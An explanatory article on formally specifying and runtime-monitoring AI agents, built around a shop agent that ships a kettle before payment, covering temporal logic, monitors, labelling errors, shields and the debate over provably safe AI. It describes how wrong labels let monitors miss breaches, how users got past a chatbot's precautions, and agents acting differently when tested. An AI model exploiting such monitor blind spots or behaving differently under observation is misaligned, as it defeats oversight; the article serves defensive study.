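# Formal Specification and Runtime Inspection of AI Behaviour

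## What it means to specify and inspect an AI system

Formal specification means stating what a system should do in a language with exact syntax and meaning, so that a machine can check whether the system did it. Engineers have long used such specifications for circuits, operating systems and other products whose failures are expensive. Some researchers now propose doing the same for artificial intelligence by formally specifying the intended behaviour, recording what the system does, and checking the record against the specification. These systems include hand-programmed agents, neural networks that recognise objects in camera images, and language-model agents, which act by calling tools such as search, email or payment functions.

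A shop might use a language-model agent for customer service. The agent answers questions, takes orders, and can call two tools, one that queries the payment service and one that ships goods from the warehouse. *Formal Methods Meet LLMs* (Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith, 2026) gives a rule that such a shop would want: the agent must not ship a product until payment is confirmed.

### One rule and one run

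Suppose that in one run a customer orders a kettle and the agent quotes a price. The customer then writes that she has paid, and the agent queries the payment service, which returns "pending". The agent calls the shipping tool anyway. A minute later, the payment service confirms the payment.

The ordered record of what the agent received, did and produced in those four steps is an execution trace. It contains a lot of text and tool calls, but the rule concerns only two things in it. A proposition is a basic yes-or-no fact from which a specification is built, and here there are two: `ship` (the agent ships the goods at this step) and `paid` (the payment service confirms the payment at this step). Somebody has to choose the propositions in advance, and that choice limits which rules can be stated and checked. If the shop has no proposition for refunds, it cannot state a rule about them.

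The labelling function determines which propositions hold at each step. It may be a few lines of code, a trained classifier, another language model or a person with a checklist. Alamdari and colleagues define it as a function from the history of inputs and outputs so far to a set of propositions. It takes the whole history because a single message may reveal only part of what matters. For example, "yes, go ahead" is unclear without the question before it. In the kettle example, a correct labelling function returns no propositions at the first two steps, `ship` at the third and `paid` at the fourth.

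A monitor is a program that reads the labelled trace and reports whether the specification is satisfied, violated or still undecided. It derives the verdict mechanically from the formula and the labels, and on this trace it reports a violation at the third step. If the labelling function is instead a language model that believes the customer's claim to have paid and marks `paid` at the second step, the same monitor with the same rule reports no violation on the same run. Labelling errors can also cause false alarms. A monitor's benign firing rate is the share of harmless runs on which it raises an alarm.

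### Linear temporal logic

The shipping rule is about order in time, which the operators of ordinary propositional logic ("not", "and", "or" and "implies") cannot express. Linear temporal logic (LTL) adds operators for this. Each LTL formula is true or false at a position in a trace, and that position serves as "now".

| Operator | Sentence | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| Next (X) | At the next step the agent asks for the order number. | `X ask_number` |
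| Always (G) | The agent never reveals a card number. | `G ¬reveal_card` |
| Eventually (F) | At some point the customer gets an answer. | `F answer` |
| Until (U) | The agent does not ship until payment is confirmed. | `¬ship U paid` |

Vardi (2008), in *From Church and Prior to PSL*, defines the operators exactly. `X φ` holds at step i if φ holds at step i + 1. `φ U ψ` holds at step i if ψ holds at some step j, where j is i or later, and φ holds at every step from i up to but not including j. The other two operators are defined using "until": `F φ` is short for `true U φ`, and `G φ` is short for `¬F¬φ`, since φ always holds if it never fails. (Many authors write the operators as symbols, with a circle for next, a square for always and a diamond for eventually.) Operators can also be nested. Vardi's standard example, `G(request → F grant)`, holds when each request is met by a grant at the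 same step or later, and the shop could use the same pattern to require that every payment leads to a shipment, by writing `G(paid → F ship)`.

The formula in the last row of the table doesn't quite express what the shop meant. "Until" in the strict LTL sense requires the payment to arrive eventually, so if a customer abandons her basket, the agent is in breach even though it shipped nothing. Weak until (W) fixes this. *Introduction to Runtime Verification*, by Bartocci, Falcone and colleagues, describes it as dropping the requirement that the second condition ever comes true. `¬ship W paid` holds if the agent waits for payment before shipping, or if payment never comes and it never ships.

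A second gap is that "until" places no condition on the step at which payment is confirmed, so a run in which the agent ships in that same step passes. If one step of the record bundles several tool calls, their order within the step is lost, so a cautious shop would write `¬ship W (paid ∧ ¬ship)`, which puts the first shipment strictly after a confirmation. The formula also doesn't restrict the agent after the first payment. Once one kettle is paid for, the agent could ship any number of unpaid ones without violating the formula, unless the propositions refer to a particular order.

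The English rule specified none of this, and a human clerk would have filled the gaps without noticing them. Bartocci and colleagues distinguish a property, which is a set of traces, from a specification, which is text that defines such a set. When the text is in English, it may be unclear which set it defines. An LTL formula always defines exactly one, though possibly not the one its author intended.

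LTL can express the order of events but not the amount of time between them. For rules such as "the temperature stays below 60 degrees for ten seconds after the alarm", engineers use signal temporal logic (STL), a related logic that handles numerical signals and explicit time intervals.

### Safety and liveness

Rules about behaviour over time come in two basic kinds. A safety property requires that something bad never happens, and any violation shows up after finitely many steps. A liveness property requires that something good eventually happens, so a violation cannot be shown by any finite trace. Leslie Lamport introduced both terms into the study of programs in *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs* (1977). He borrowed them from Petri nets, a graphical notation for concurrent processes.

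"Never reveal a card number" is a safety property. If the agent breaks it, the breach happens at a specific step, and nothing later can undo it. "Every paid order eventually ships" is a liveness property, because an order that hasn't shipped after six months might still ship later. Formally, a property is a liveness property if every finite trace has some infinite continuation under which the property holds (Tripakis, 2019, *Safety and Liveness*).

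Many useful rules combine safety and liveness. A theorem that Tripakis credits to Alpern and Schneider (1985) establishes that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. For example, the strict version of the shipping rule, `¬ship U paid`, is equivalent to `¬ship W paid` together with `F paid`. The first part is the safety property, which the shop cares about. The second is the liveness property, which concerns the customer's conduct more than the agent's. Adding a deadline turns a liveness property into a safety property. "Ship within three days of payment" fails at a definite moment, provided that the trace records the time, and most service contracts take that form.

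### All runs, or the run at hand

Formal verification checks whether every possible run of a modelled system satisfies a specification, while runtime verification checks whether one particular run does, either as it happens or afterwards from a log.

For the first, the shop would need a model of its order system that lists the states an order can be in (new, pending, paid, shipped) and the permitted moves between them. Each path through the model produces a trace, and the model satisfies the formula if the formula allows every such trace. Model checking tests this automatically. It is practical mainly for systems with finitely many states, and even then the number of states can grow exponentially with the size of the design, which is known as the state-explosion problem. If the test succeeds, the result applies even to runs that nobody has observed.

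Runtime verification only has to check whether a single trace belongs to the allowed set, which is a much easier computation. Leucker and Schallhart (2008), in *A Brief Account of Runtime Verification*, point out that it also works on a black box, a system whose inner workings the checker cannot see, because it examines what the real system did and needs no model of it. That suits a company that rents its language model from another company and sees only inputs and outputs. However, runtime verification covers only the runs it observes, so a month of logs without violations does not prove that the system will handle next month's requests correctly.

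Ranking either proof or runtime verification above the other would be a mistake. A proof applies to a model of the system, and Leucker and Schallhart note that the implementation may behave slightly differently from what the model predicts. They therefore treat runtime verification as a complement to proof, a way to check the proof's assumptions on the real system.

Strictly speaking, runtime verification only detects violations. The monitor in the shop reports that the kettle shipped too early, but it does not stop the shipment. A shield is a component derived from the specification that blocks or replaces an action before it breaks the rule. In the shop, a shield would sit between the agent and the shipping tool and block the call until the payment service had confirmed payment.

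### Two separate hopes

People who recommend this approach for AI usually hope it will provide alignment and explainability, though either can be achieved without the other. Alignment here has the limited sense that the system does what its specification states. Explainability means that a person can see what the system did, which rule it broke and why.

If the shield on the shipping tool works, no unpaid parcel leaves the warehouse, and the shop has alignment with respect to that rule. But the shop may still have no explanation of the agent's behaviour. If the shield keeps no record, nobody will learn that the agent tried to ship early forty times last week, or what in those conversations prompted it. Similarly, a correct mathematical proof that a neural network never produces a certain output can leave the network as opaque as before.

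The kettle example is the reverse case. The monitoring algorithm that Alamdari and colleagues propose returns a verdict and a "witness", which lists the steps that changed the rule's status, with the input, the output, the propositions that held and the part of the formula still to be met. For the kettle, the witness would show a shipment at the third step with no confirmation before it. This explains the failure well, but only after it has happened. The explanation is still useful. In 2024 Air Canada had to answer for false statements its chatbot had made, a case that Alamdari and colleagues cite as a warning to companies adopting such systems. A company in that position wants to know exactly what its agent did.

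A witness explains why the monitor reached its verdict, but not why the agent called the shipping tool while the payment was pending. The causes of that call lie in the model's training and internal computation, which the trace does not contain. Experiments are also needed to determine how well people without training in logic can read the formulas.

Alignment in this sense is limited because the check covers only the written rule, and the shop wants more than the rule requires. An agent that ships an order to a thief with a stolen card still follows the rule perfectly, as long as the payment service confirmed the charge first.

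### From programs to learned components

Temporal logic began in philosophy. Vardi traces it to Arthur Prior, who wanted to reason about free will and divine foreknowledge and developed a logic of tenses in the 1950s. Amir Pnueli brought it to computing. At the time, theories of program correctness mostly dealt with programs that start, compute a result and stop, so correctness was a relation between input and output. An operating system has no final result, and it usually halts only when something has gone wrong. In *The Temporal Logic of Programs* (1977), Pnueli argued that the correctness of such a program depends on how it behaves over time, for instance on whether it eventually grants every request. His paper used two operators, F and G, and the now standard form of the logic adds "next" and "until". Model checking followed in the early 1980s. Runtime verification took its name as a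 field from a workshop in 2001, although Bartocci and colleagues stress that research on monitoring is much older.

All this work could take for granted that the meaning of a program's state was known, an assumption that later proved important. Pnueli describes the state as a pair consisting of the labelled location the program has reached in its code and the current values of its variables. Propositions are easy to define over such a state. To require that two processes are never in their critical sections (code that only one process may run at a time) together, he needs only to name the locations in each section. Similarly, a hand-written order system has a field for payment status, and the labelling function for `paid` looks the field up. The field may hold a wrong value because of a bug or fraud, but it is still clear what the field represents.

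In the 2010s, formal-methods researchers began to work seriously on systems with learned components, whose behaviour comes from training rather than written rules. A learned component's internal state is a long list of unnamed numbers, none of which is the payment-status field. A camera system is hard even to specify, since nobody has an exact definition of "pedestrian" in terms of pixels to check the network against. Alamdari and colleagues note that traditional monitoring assumes propositions that are fully observable and well defined, while a language model produces free text that a person or program has to interpret. Their proof that the monitor's verdicts are sound assumes a labelling function that never assigns a wrong proposition or misses a relevant one.

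By this measure the shipping rule is an easy case. The agent is a learned component, but the tools around it are ordinary programs. A call to the shipping tool and a confirmation from the payment service are both named events, so code can evaluate both propositions without interpreting the agent's prose. Alamdari and colleagues also give a harder rule: the agent must always greet the customer warmly and provide its identification number before going on. A program can search the text for the number, but the labelling function for "warmly" has to be a person or another trained model.

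The informal alternative is to leave the rules in ordinary language. In constitutional AI, for example, a language model judges outputs against a list of written principles. The people who write the principles can ask for warmth or tact without first defining either or choosing propositions. But the principles then lack an exact meaning, so two careful readers may disagree about whether a given run complied and have no procedure for settling it.

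## What a monitor can and cannot conclude from a trace

An LTL formula is true or false of an infinite trace, but a monitor has observed only finitely many steps at any time. In 2006 Andreas Bauer, Martin Leucker and Christian Schallhart proposed that a monitor should consider every way the trace could continue. It reports "satisfied" if every infinite continuation satisfies the formula, "violated" if none does, and "undecided" otherwise. This three-valued version of LTL is called LTL₃.

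"Satisfied" and "violated" are permanent, since adding steps to a trace only removes possible continuations. "Undecided" lasts until further steps settle the matter, which may never happen. Amjad, van Glabbeek and O'Connor (2026) point out in *The Infinite, in Finite Time* that "undecided" means there is no answer yet, not that the formula has a third truth value.

"Every continuation" includes continuations that the real system could never produce, so a monitor may stay undecided when someone who knew the system could decide. Bollig (2026), in *Runtime Verification*, gives the example of a system that repeats a signal `p`, at some point emits either `r` or an error `e`, and then repeats `p` forever. The rule is that no error ever occurs. A monitor without a model of the system can never confirm this, because an error might always come next, but a monitor with the model can confirm it as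 soon as it sees `r`. Similarly, if the shop's order system treats cancellation as final, a monitor with a model of that system can confirm the rule "this order never ships" once the customer cancels. Nobody has a comparable model of what a language model will write next, so a monitor for an agent usually has to allow for every continuation.

### Rewriting the rule after each step

LTL progression computes verdicts without listing possible continuations of the trace. After each step, it rewrites the formula into what the rest of the trace must satisfy. The method comes from 1990s research on automated planning. Alamdari and colleagues build their monitoring algorithm, TRAC (Temporal Rule Assessment and Compliance), on it.

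`prg(φ)` is the result of rewriting φ after a step. A proposition becomes True if the labelling function assigned it to that step and False if not. "Not", "and" and "or" stay in place, and their parts are rewritten by the same rules. The temporal operators change as follows.

| Formula before the step | Formula for the rest of the trace |
|---|---|
| `X φ` | `φ` |
| `G φ` | `prg(φ) ∧ G φ` |
| `F φ` | `prg(φ) ∨ F φ` |
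| `φ U ψ` | `prg(ψ) ∨ (prg(φ) ∧ (φ U ψ))` |
| `φ W ψ` | `prg(ψ) ∨ (prg(φ) ∧ (φ W ψ))` |

At each step, the monitor rewrites the formula so that the trace satisfies the old formula from the current step exactly when it satisfies the new one from the next step. If the formula ever becomes True or False, no continuation of the trace can change that result.

The kettle run violates the rule against shipping before payment, `¬ship W paid`. Neither `ship` nor `paid` holds at the first two steps, so each rewrite gives `False ∨ (True ∧ (¬ship W paid))`, which simplifies to the rule itself. At the third step `ship` holds and `paid` doesn't, so the rewrite gives `False ∨ (False ∧ (¬ship W paid))`. This simplifies to False, and the monitor reports a violation. The payment confirmation at the fourth step can't change the verdict, because False always progresses to False. If the confirmation had come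 at the third step and the shipment at the fourth, the formula would have become True at the third step and the verdict would have been permanently "satisfied".

The rule "every invoice is eventually paid" is written `G(invoice → F paid)`, where the implication is short for `¬invoice ∨ F paid`. At a step with an invoice and no payment, the implication progresses to `False ∨ (False ∨ F paid)`, which simplifies to `F paid`. The monitor then keeps this obligation alongside the original rule until a payment arrives.

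| Step | Propositions | Formula for the rest of the trace | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | `G(invoice → F paid)` | undecided |
| 2 | `invoice` | `F paid ∧ G(invoice → F paid)` | undecided |
| 3 | none | `F paid ∧ G(invoice → F paid)` | undecided |
| 4 | `paid` | `G(invoice → F paid)` | undecided |

The last column never changes, however long the run. After any finite trace, invoices could keep coming with no further payment, which would violate the rule, or a payment could come at every step, which would satisfy it. Amjad and colleagues prove this for the same formula, with requests and acknowledgements in place of invoices and payments, and conclude that no runtime monitor will ever be useful for this property.

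The third column is more useful than this suggests, though the point about the verdicts is right. `F paid` appears there exactly while a bill is open, which an accounts department would want to know. The department has to write a separate formula for each invoice number, because with a single proposition, two open invoices leave `F paid ∧ F paid`, which is the same as `F paid`, so one payment clears both.

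### Deadlines, endings and provisional answers

A deadline makes the invoice rule refutable. If payment must come at the same step as the invoice or within the next two steps, the rule is `G(invoice → (paid ∨ X paid ∨ X X paid))`. If payment doesn't come at the invoice's step, the monitor still has to check `paid ∨ X paid`. After another step without payment, this becomes `paid`, and after a second it becomes False. The monitor can therefore report a violation two steps after the invoice.

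This deadline is measured in steps of the trace, not days. If an account is inactive for a month, the trace may gain no steps, and the deadline never arrives. The monitor needs a clock that adds a step every day, or a logic with explicit time such as STL. The new rule is also stricter than the old one because a customer who pays late has broken it, so somebody has to decide how much time to allow for payment.

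Sometimes the run has ended, as when an auditor reads the file of a closed account. The auditor can then treat the last step as the end and use a version of LTL for finite traces in which "eventually" means "before the end". Under that reading, an unpaid invoice in the file violates the rule that every invoice is eventually paid.

Bauer and his co-authors proposed RV-LTL as a compromise for runs that are still going. Where LTL₃ would report "undecided", RV-LTL gives the verdict that would apply if the run stopped now, and labels it presumptive. The invoice rule is presumptively violated while an invoice is unpaid and presumptively satisfied otherwise. Amjad and colleagues consider this ad hoc. Their example is a light that alternates between on and off, with the rule that it must be on infinitely often. The light follows this rule, but the presumptive verdict flips at every step. A billing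 log cut off at midnight has the same problem, since it will often end with an invoice that nobody has had time to pay.

Monitors are useful for some liveness properties. One is `F answer`, the rule that the customer gets an answer at some point. A monitor reports "satisfied" as soon as the answer arrives.

For some formulas, a monitor can reach a verdict only early in the trace. The formula `X id ∨ G(complaint → F reply)` says that either the agent identifies itself at the second step or every complaint eventually gets a reply. If the agent identifies itself on time, the verdict is "satisfied". If it doesn't, the verdict depends on the second half, which no further observation can settle. Bauer and his co-authors call a trace after which no verdict is possible an "ugly" prefix, and the shop can switch the monitor off once it sees one. Amjad and colleagues prove that safety properties never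 have ugly prefixes, and neither do properties whose satisfaction always shows up after finitely many steps. The same holds for any combination of finitely many such properties with "and", "or" and "not".

### Late verdicts

Progression gives the right verdict only if the monitor's simplification can detect when a formula is equivalent to true or false. Suppose a company combines two policies, "the agent always replies in English" and "the agent eventually replies in French", where each reply is in one language. No trace satisfies the resulting formula, `G english ∧ F ¬english`, so LTL₃ gives "violated" before the first step. But progression with ordinary simplification returns the same formula after each English reply, so the monitor reports "undecided" for as long as the agent keeps replying in English.

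Amjad and colleagues prove that progression matches LTL₃ exactly on finite traces if the simplifier recognises every formula that is always true or always false. They checked their proofs in the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL, a program that verifies each step. Such a simplifier exists but is slow, so practical monitors use weaker ones. These also usually keep the formula from growing too large, although some formulas can still grow exponentially.

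Alamdari and colleagues accept the resulting delay and cite Bauer and Falcone, who argue that the problematic formulas are rare in real specifications. That seems plausible for single rules, but a long policy written by several people is more likely to contain a contradiction. Checking the rules against each other before deployment would catch it.

### Soundness, and what wrong labels do to it

Alamdari and colleagues prove that TRAC never returns a wrong verdict if the labelling function is perfect, with no wrong or missing propositions. Under that condition, for any LTL formula and any finite history of inputs and outputs, if TRAC returns "violated", no extension of the history satisfies the formula, and if it returns "satisfied", no extension violates it.

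The proof is short because the theorem follows from the known soundness of progression. The only difficulty is meeting the theorem's condition, which is realistic for `ship` and `paid` but not for a warm greeting.

Suppose the rule is `G ¬reveal_card` and the agent never reveals a card number. The labelling function is a language model that wrongly marks `reveal_card` on 1% of steps, and its errors are independent. The chance that a run of 100 steps has no false label is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37. In the other 63% of runs, the formula becomes False and stays False, so the monitor's benign firing rate is 63%, even though the labelling function is right on 99% of steps and the monitor evaluates the formula correctly. For the rate to fall to 1% on runs of this length, the labelling function could wrongly mark only about one step in 10,000.

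Unlike the chance of a false alarm, the chance of missing a given event does not grow with the length of the run. If the labelling function misses 1% of real card disclosures, the monitor misses a single disclosure 1% of the time, whether the run has ten steps or ten thousand. For an "always" rule, longer runs therefore mostly increase the number of false alarms.

For the shipping rule, a false label can also hide a breach. One false `paid` label turns `¬ship W paid` into True, and the monitor then reports "satisfied" even if the agent ships without payment. If 1% of steps have a false `paid` label, then after 100 steps without a real payment there is a 63% chance that the monitor can no longer detect a breach.

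These figures depend heavily on the independence assumption. A language model that mistakes order numbers for card numbers will probably do so throughout a conversation full of order numbers, and rarely elsewhere. With the same average error rate of 1% per step, the share of 100-step runs with at least one false label could be anywhere from 1%, if the errors are concentrated in as few runs as possible, to 100%, if each run contains one. The average error rate alone therefore doesn't determine how often the monitor will raise false alarms.

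An error rate of 1% is also fairly optimistic. Alamdari and colleagues measured the accuracy of six language models as labelling functions in three simulated environments and found values from 77% to 99%. (These accuracies combine false labels and missed ones, so they cannot simply replace the 1% in the calculation.)

A version of TRAC that resets is meant to fix a monitor that reports violations too readily. After each definite verdict, it starts again from the original formula, so a company can count how often an agent breaks a rule instead of learning only that it did so once. A reset doesn't remove false alarms, and it discards whatever the monitor was tracking. If two invoices become overdue a day apart, the reset after the first violation erases the pending deadline for the second.

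Another approach is to add verdicts for uncertainty. *Runtime Verification via Rational Monitor with Imperfect Information* (2024) adds several for a monitor that cannot see everything. One means that, given what the monitor can observe, no continuation will ever satisfy or violate the rule. Another means that the answer is still unknown but will never be "violated". These verdicts would help when the labelling function can return "don't know", but not when it returns a definite but wrong label.

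Even a very careful labelling function cannot reveal an error that has no observable effect. Bollig describes a system in which an error can occur at a step that looks like any other to the observer, and nothing visible changes afterwards. Runs with and without the error produce identical observations, so no monitor can distinguish them. In a second system, a visible signal always follows the error, so the observer can work out afterwards that the error happened. But the signal may come arbitrarily late, so no length of time without one is enough to conclude that no error has occurred.

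### What a witness explains

TRAC adds an entry to its witness only when a step changes the formula. A breach of the invoice rule with a two-step deadline produces three entries for the unpaid invoice: the invoice itself and each of the two steps without payment.

If the labels are correct, the witness proves the verdict, and a reader can redo the rewriting by hand to confirm that it ends in False. The reader can also check the labels, because each entry includes the original input and output. When the monitor wrongly reports that the agent revealed a card number, a person can see in the entry that it was an order number and dismiss the alarm in a few seconds. This makes the 63% easier to tolerate if the shop has a hundred runs a day, but not if it has a million.

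The formula determines which steps the witness includes, and a person investigating the breach would not always choose the same ones. In the kettle run, only the third step changes the formula, so the witness has one entry, the shipment. At the second step, the payment service had returned "pending". This is probably the most damning fact in the run, because it means the agent had the right information and shipped anyway. The witness omits it because `¬ship W paid` treats a pending payment the same as no payment.

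The witness also can't show why the agent shipped. The agent may have mistaken "pending" for a confirmation, or given the customer's claim more weight than the payment service's reply, and the trace could be the same in both cases.

The shop could learn more by rerunning the conversation without the customer's claim to have paid and checking how often the agent still ships. If it ships much less often, the claim was part of the cause. An LTL monitor can't establish this because it doesn't compare runs.

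### Rules about several runs at once

Some requirements are about how runs relate to one another. The classic case is non-interference, which requires that secret inputs make no difference to what an outsider can observe. If two runs have the same public inputs, they must have the same public outputs, whatever the secrets were. Michael Clarkson and Fred Schneider named such requirements hyperproperties. An ordinary property is a set of traces, so each trace can be tested for membership separately. Because a hyperproperty is a set of sets of traces, the test applies only to the full set of the system's traces.

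Suppose the shop's agent can see each customer's purchase history but must not let it affect the prices it quotes. In one run it quotes £40 for a kettle. In another it quotes £45 to a customer who asked for the same kettle in the same words. Neither trace contains a bad step, and the problem appears only when the two are compared, so no LTL formula that a monitor checks on one trace at a time can express it. Nor can such a formula express the requirement that an agent behave the same whether or not it has reason to think it is being tested.

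For a deterministic program, two runs with the same public inputs but different public outputs are enough to refute non-interference. A log may never contain such a pair, but a company that can rerun its system can look for one by changing only the secret input. Confirming non-interference is much harder because it is a claim about all pairs of runs. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so they may give different outputs for identical inputs. The company would then have to compare how often each output occurs over many runs, which gives a statistical estimate rather than a definite answer.

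### What stopping a run can enforce

So far the monitor has only reported. If it can also halt the agent, it can prevent some breaches. Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) characterises which rules such a mechanism can enforce. The mechanism gains control at every relevant event, stops the run if the event would break the rule, and is itself safe from tampering. It can enforce only safety properties, because it accepts a run on the basis of that run alone and rejects a run on the basis of the steps so far. The slides *Science of Security Historical Perspective* present the theorem and these two features.

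The first feature excludes non-interference, which depends on other runs. The second excludes "every invoice is eventually paid". An unpaid invoice never justifies stopping the system, because the payment could still come and stopping would prevent it. Basin et al. (2012) summarise the result in similar terms and then set out to refine it, arguing that Schneider's setting has several limitations.

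A monitor can enforce a rule by halting the system only if the rule is a safety property, but in practice some safety properties can't be enforced this way. The deadline made the invoice rule a safety property, so a monitor can detect a breach at a definite moment. But the rule is broken when the third day arrives, and no monitor can block that. The rule against early shipment is easier to enforce because it is broken by a call to a tool that the shop controls.

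A mechanism that can suppress individual actions and insert its own can enforce some properties that aren't safety properties. For instance, it could pay an overdue invoice itself. A shield that replaces a forbidden action with a permitted one also does more than halt the system, and somebody has to decide what the replacement should be.

### Rice's theorem

An alternative to monitoring runs is to analyse the agent's program once to determine whether it can ever break a rule. Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, limits how general such an analysis can be. If some programs have a given property of input-output behaviour and others lack it, no algorithm can correctly determine for every program whether it has that property.

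Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can decide, for every program and input, whether the program finishes. It follows that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether it ever prints a card number. For any program P and any input, we can write a new program that runs P on that input, discards whatever P prints, and then prints a card number. The new program prints a card number exactly when P finishes, so an algorithm that could decide whether any program prints a card number could also decide whether P finishes.

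The theorem rules out only a method that always decides the question for arbitrary programs. It doesn't rule out proving that a particular program never prints a card number, and that proof may take one line if the program has no access to card numbers and no way to produce one. It also doesn't apply to restricted classes of systems, such as those with finitely many states, for which model checking can decide such questions. The theorem also allows analyses that may answer "don't know", which programmers use every day. Checking a recorded run is easier still, because the log is finite and the monitor stops at its last step.

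A physical computer has finite memory and therefore finitely many states, so Rice's theorem doesn't strictly apply to it, but there are far too many states to search. A neural network that maps one image to one label performs a fixed number of operations and always finishes, so the obstacles to proving things about it are the computation required and the lack of a specification. An agent that can write and run its own code is much closer to an arbitrary program, so it makes sense to prove something about a smaller component instead. The shield on the shipping tool is simple enough for a complete proof, which holds whatever the agent does, as long as the agent has no other way to ship.

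## The dispute over guarantees for whole AI systems

A shield on a shipping tool is small enough to prove correct, but it protects the shop from only one mistake. Some researchers want a mathematical guarantee for a whole AI system, including its effects on the people and machines around it. Others, including people who build verification tools, think such guarantees are unachievable for the most important dangers. No general-purpose AI system has such a guarantee yet, so both sides rely mostly on argument.

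### Provably safe systems

*Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) starts from the fact that proofs are hard to find but easy to check. The number of candidate proofs grows exponentially with their length, so the search may need a very capable AI. But a checker for Metamath, a language for formal mathematics, takes only 300 lines of Python. People could therefore let an AI they don't trust write both a program and a proof that the program meets its specification. This would work as long as people keep control of the specification and the checker, because no AI, however intelligent, can prove a false theorem.

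Software that comes with such a proof is called proof-carrying code, an idea from George Necula's 1998 thesis. Tegmark and Omohundro want to extend it to hardware, with processors that run only proven code and secure devices that check a formal rule before a machine acts. In one of their scenarios, terrorists use an AI to design a virus, hire a laboratory to make it and spread it with drones. The design software, the processors, the DNA synthesiser and the drones would each require a proof of safety, so the attack would have to get past all of them.

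They also argue that this is the only path to guaranteed control. By Gödel's completeness theorem, a statement that holds in every model of some axioms has a proof from those axioms. Computers have finitely many states, so if a safety property has no proof, there must be some way to violate it, which a sufficiently capable adversary may find.

This is right about whether a proof exists, but the state-explosion problem may make that proof infeasible to find. A company that searches for a proof and fails can't tell whether its system is dangerous or just hard to prove safe.

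### World model, specification and verifier

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes a more general scheme. Its co-authors include Tegmark, Omohundro and the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. They argue that testing alone can't justify high confidence. For example, OpenAI tested ChatGPT for months, but users found ways around its precautions within a day of its release.

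A guaranteed safe system in their sense has three parts besides the AI itself. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect the world. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. "Safety" here covers any important requirement, not only safety properties in the technical sense. A verifier produces a certificate that the AI meets the specification, relative to the world model.

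Formally, the AI is a policy π, which takes the history of observations and actions and returns a probability distribution over the next action. The world model m takes a state of the world and an action, and returns a set of probability distributions over the next state and observation. It returns a set because the modeller may not know the right probabilities. The specification ψ gives each pair of policy and world model a number from 0 to 1, and the verifier computes or estimates ψ(π, m). The system qualifies if the result falls in a permitted range. Dalrymple and colleagues think society should ideally choose this range by collective deliberation.

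The shop example shows how the parts would work together in a proof. So far `paid` has meant that the payment service returned a confirmation, but the shop wants the money itself. Suppose its world model puts the chance of a false confirmation at no more than 1 in 10,000 per order, and its specification requires the chance of an order shipping unpaid to be below 1 in 1,000. The verifier first proves that the shield never lets an order ship without a confirmation. An order can then ship unpaid only if its confirmation was false, so the verifier certifies that the chance of this is at most 1 in 10,000, which meets the specification.

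The proof required no analysis of the language model, but the figure of 1 in 10,000 came from payment records or somebody's judgement, and the proof can't make it more accurate. If thieves learn to forge confirmations, the shop will lose kettles even though the proof is still valid.

Dalrymple and colleagues rank the options for the world model, the specification and the verifier by how much safety they would provide. World models range from a trained black-box simulator to models proved to be sound simplifications of physics. Verifiers range from ad hoc tests to proofs short enough for a person to read. One of the middle options for the specification is a logical formula whose terms get their meaning from neural networks. This puts a learned labelling function inside the specification, so the function's mistakes become mistakes in the guarantee.

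They also recommend monitoring the system in use for signs that the world model is wrong, and keeping a trustworthy backup ready to take over. Switching the system off isn't always safe, for instance when it is driving a car.

### Two efforts to build the parts

The Safeguarded AI programme at ARIA, the United Kingdom's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, also separates an inventive, untrusted proposer from a small, trusted checker. One of its projects is alifib, an experimental programming language and proof assistant that runs in a browser. A person or a language model proposes each step, and a small kernel accepts or rejects it.

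Alifib represents a run of a program as an object that its kernel has checked. When it evaluates 57 × (12 + 30), it can return the whole computation, ending in 2394. This execution trace itself proves that each step followed the rules. Alifib works today, but its examples are limited to string rewriting, arithmetic and abstract mathematics. It could help to build a verifier, but somebody would still have to supply the world model.

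Scalable formal oversight is a narrower proposal. Max von Hippel, co-founder of a company that automates formalisation, describes it in the letter *Proofs, Not Prayers*. A user asks an AI for a calculator app, for example, and requires a proof that the app has certain properties, such as no vulnerabilities. A theorem prover checks the proof before anyone uses the app. The proposal also includes runtime monitors that enforce rules about what an AI may access.

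Von Hippel acknowledges the method's limits. It covers only what people can prove or disprove, so it won't stop a model from teaching someone to make a chemical weapon. It also costs more than having no safety system, and people who run openly released models on their own computers would have to choose to use it.

### Three different claims

Much of the disagreement comes from using "proof of safety" for three different claims.

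| Subject of the claim | Example from the shop | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Software | The shield never passes a shipping call without a confirmation. | The compiler and processor work as the proof assumes. |
| A model of the world | In the model, at most 1 order in 10,000 ships unpaid. | The same, and a correct derivation from the model's assumptions. |
| The world | In reality, at most 1 order in 10,000 ships unpaid. | All of the above, and evidence that the model fits real banks and customers. |

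Mathematics can establish the first two claims, given their assumptions, but the third always needs evidence as well. For the Perseverance rover's Mars landing in 2021, engineers at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory used formal verification to rule out certain failures in the onboard software, but they had no proof that the rover would land safely.

Dalrymple and colleagues promise only the second claim, since their definition makes the certificate relative to a world model. Tegmark and Omohundro often write as if the third were achievable, for example when they require designs for new molecules to be "provably safe for humans".

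### Modelling biology and people

Critics of both papers object that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like a complete set of symbolic rules from which to derive such a result. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes an older form of the objection from the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who worried that the next revision of physics could make a safety proof irrelevant.

Omohundro answers that the known laws of physics already cover everything in ordinary human experience, and that engineers have formal models built on them. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that quantum gravity makes no difference to today's AI systems. A specification could also require the system to stay within conditions where current theories are known to be accurate.

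This is a good answer to Goertzel but a weaker one to the critics. Knowing the laws that govern every atom in a cell doesn't provide a model of the cell that a computer can run. Engineers calculate the strength of a steel beam from measurements of steel, not from particle physics. Models based on such measurements can be excellent, but their accuracy is an empirical matter. Dalrymple and colleagues themselves expect that connecting models to fundamental physics will require immense computations.

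The feasibility of a guarantee depends on the exact claim, as DNA synthesis shows. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* includes among its near-term goals a synthesiser that provably can't make certain pathogens. If the specification is a list of forbidden sequences, the proof is mostly about software that compares strings, and is quite feasible. But the paper also describes an AI that would verify, for any given sequence, that the risk of harmful applications is below a set bound. That requires predicting what an unfamiliar virus would do in a human body. A human body has about 36 trillion cells, and a leading simulation in 2022 covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell.

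Critics who attack only the broader goal are therefore unfair to the proposal. But the terrorists in Tegmark and Omohundro's scenario design their own virus, so a list of known pathogens might not stop them.

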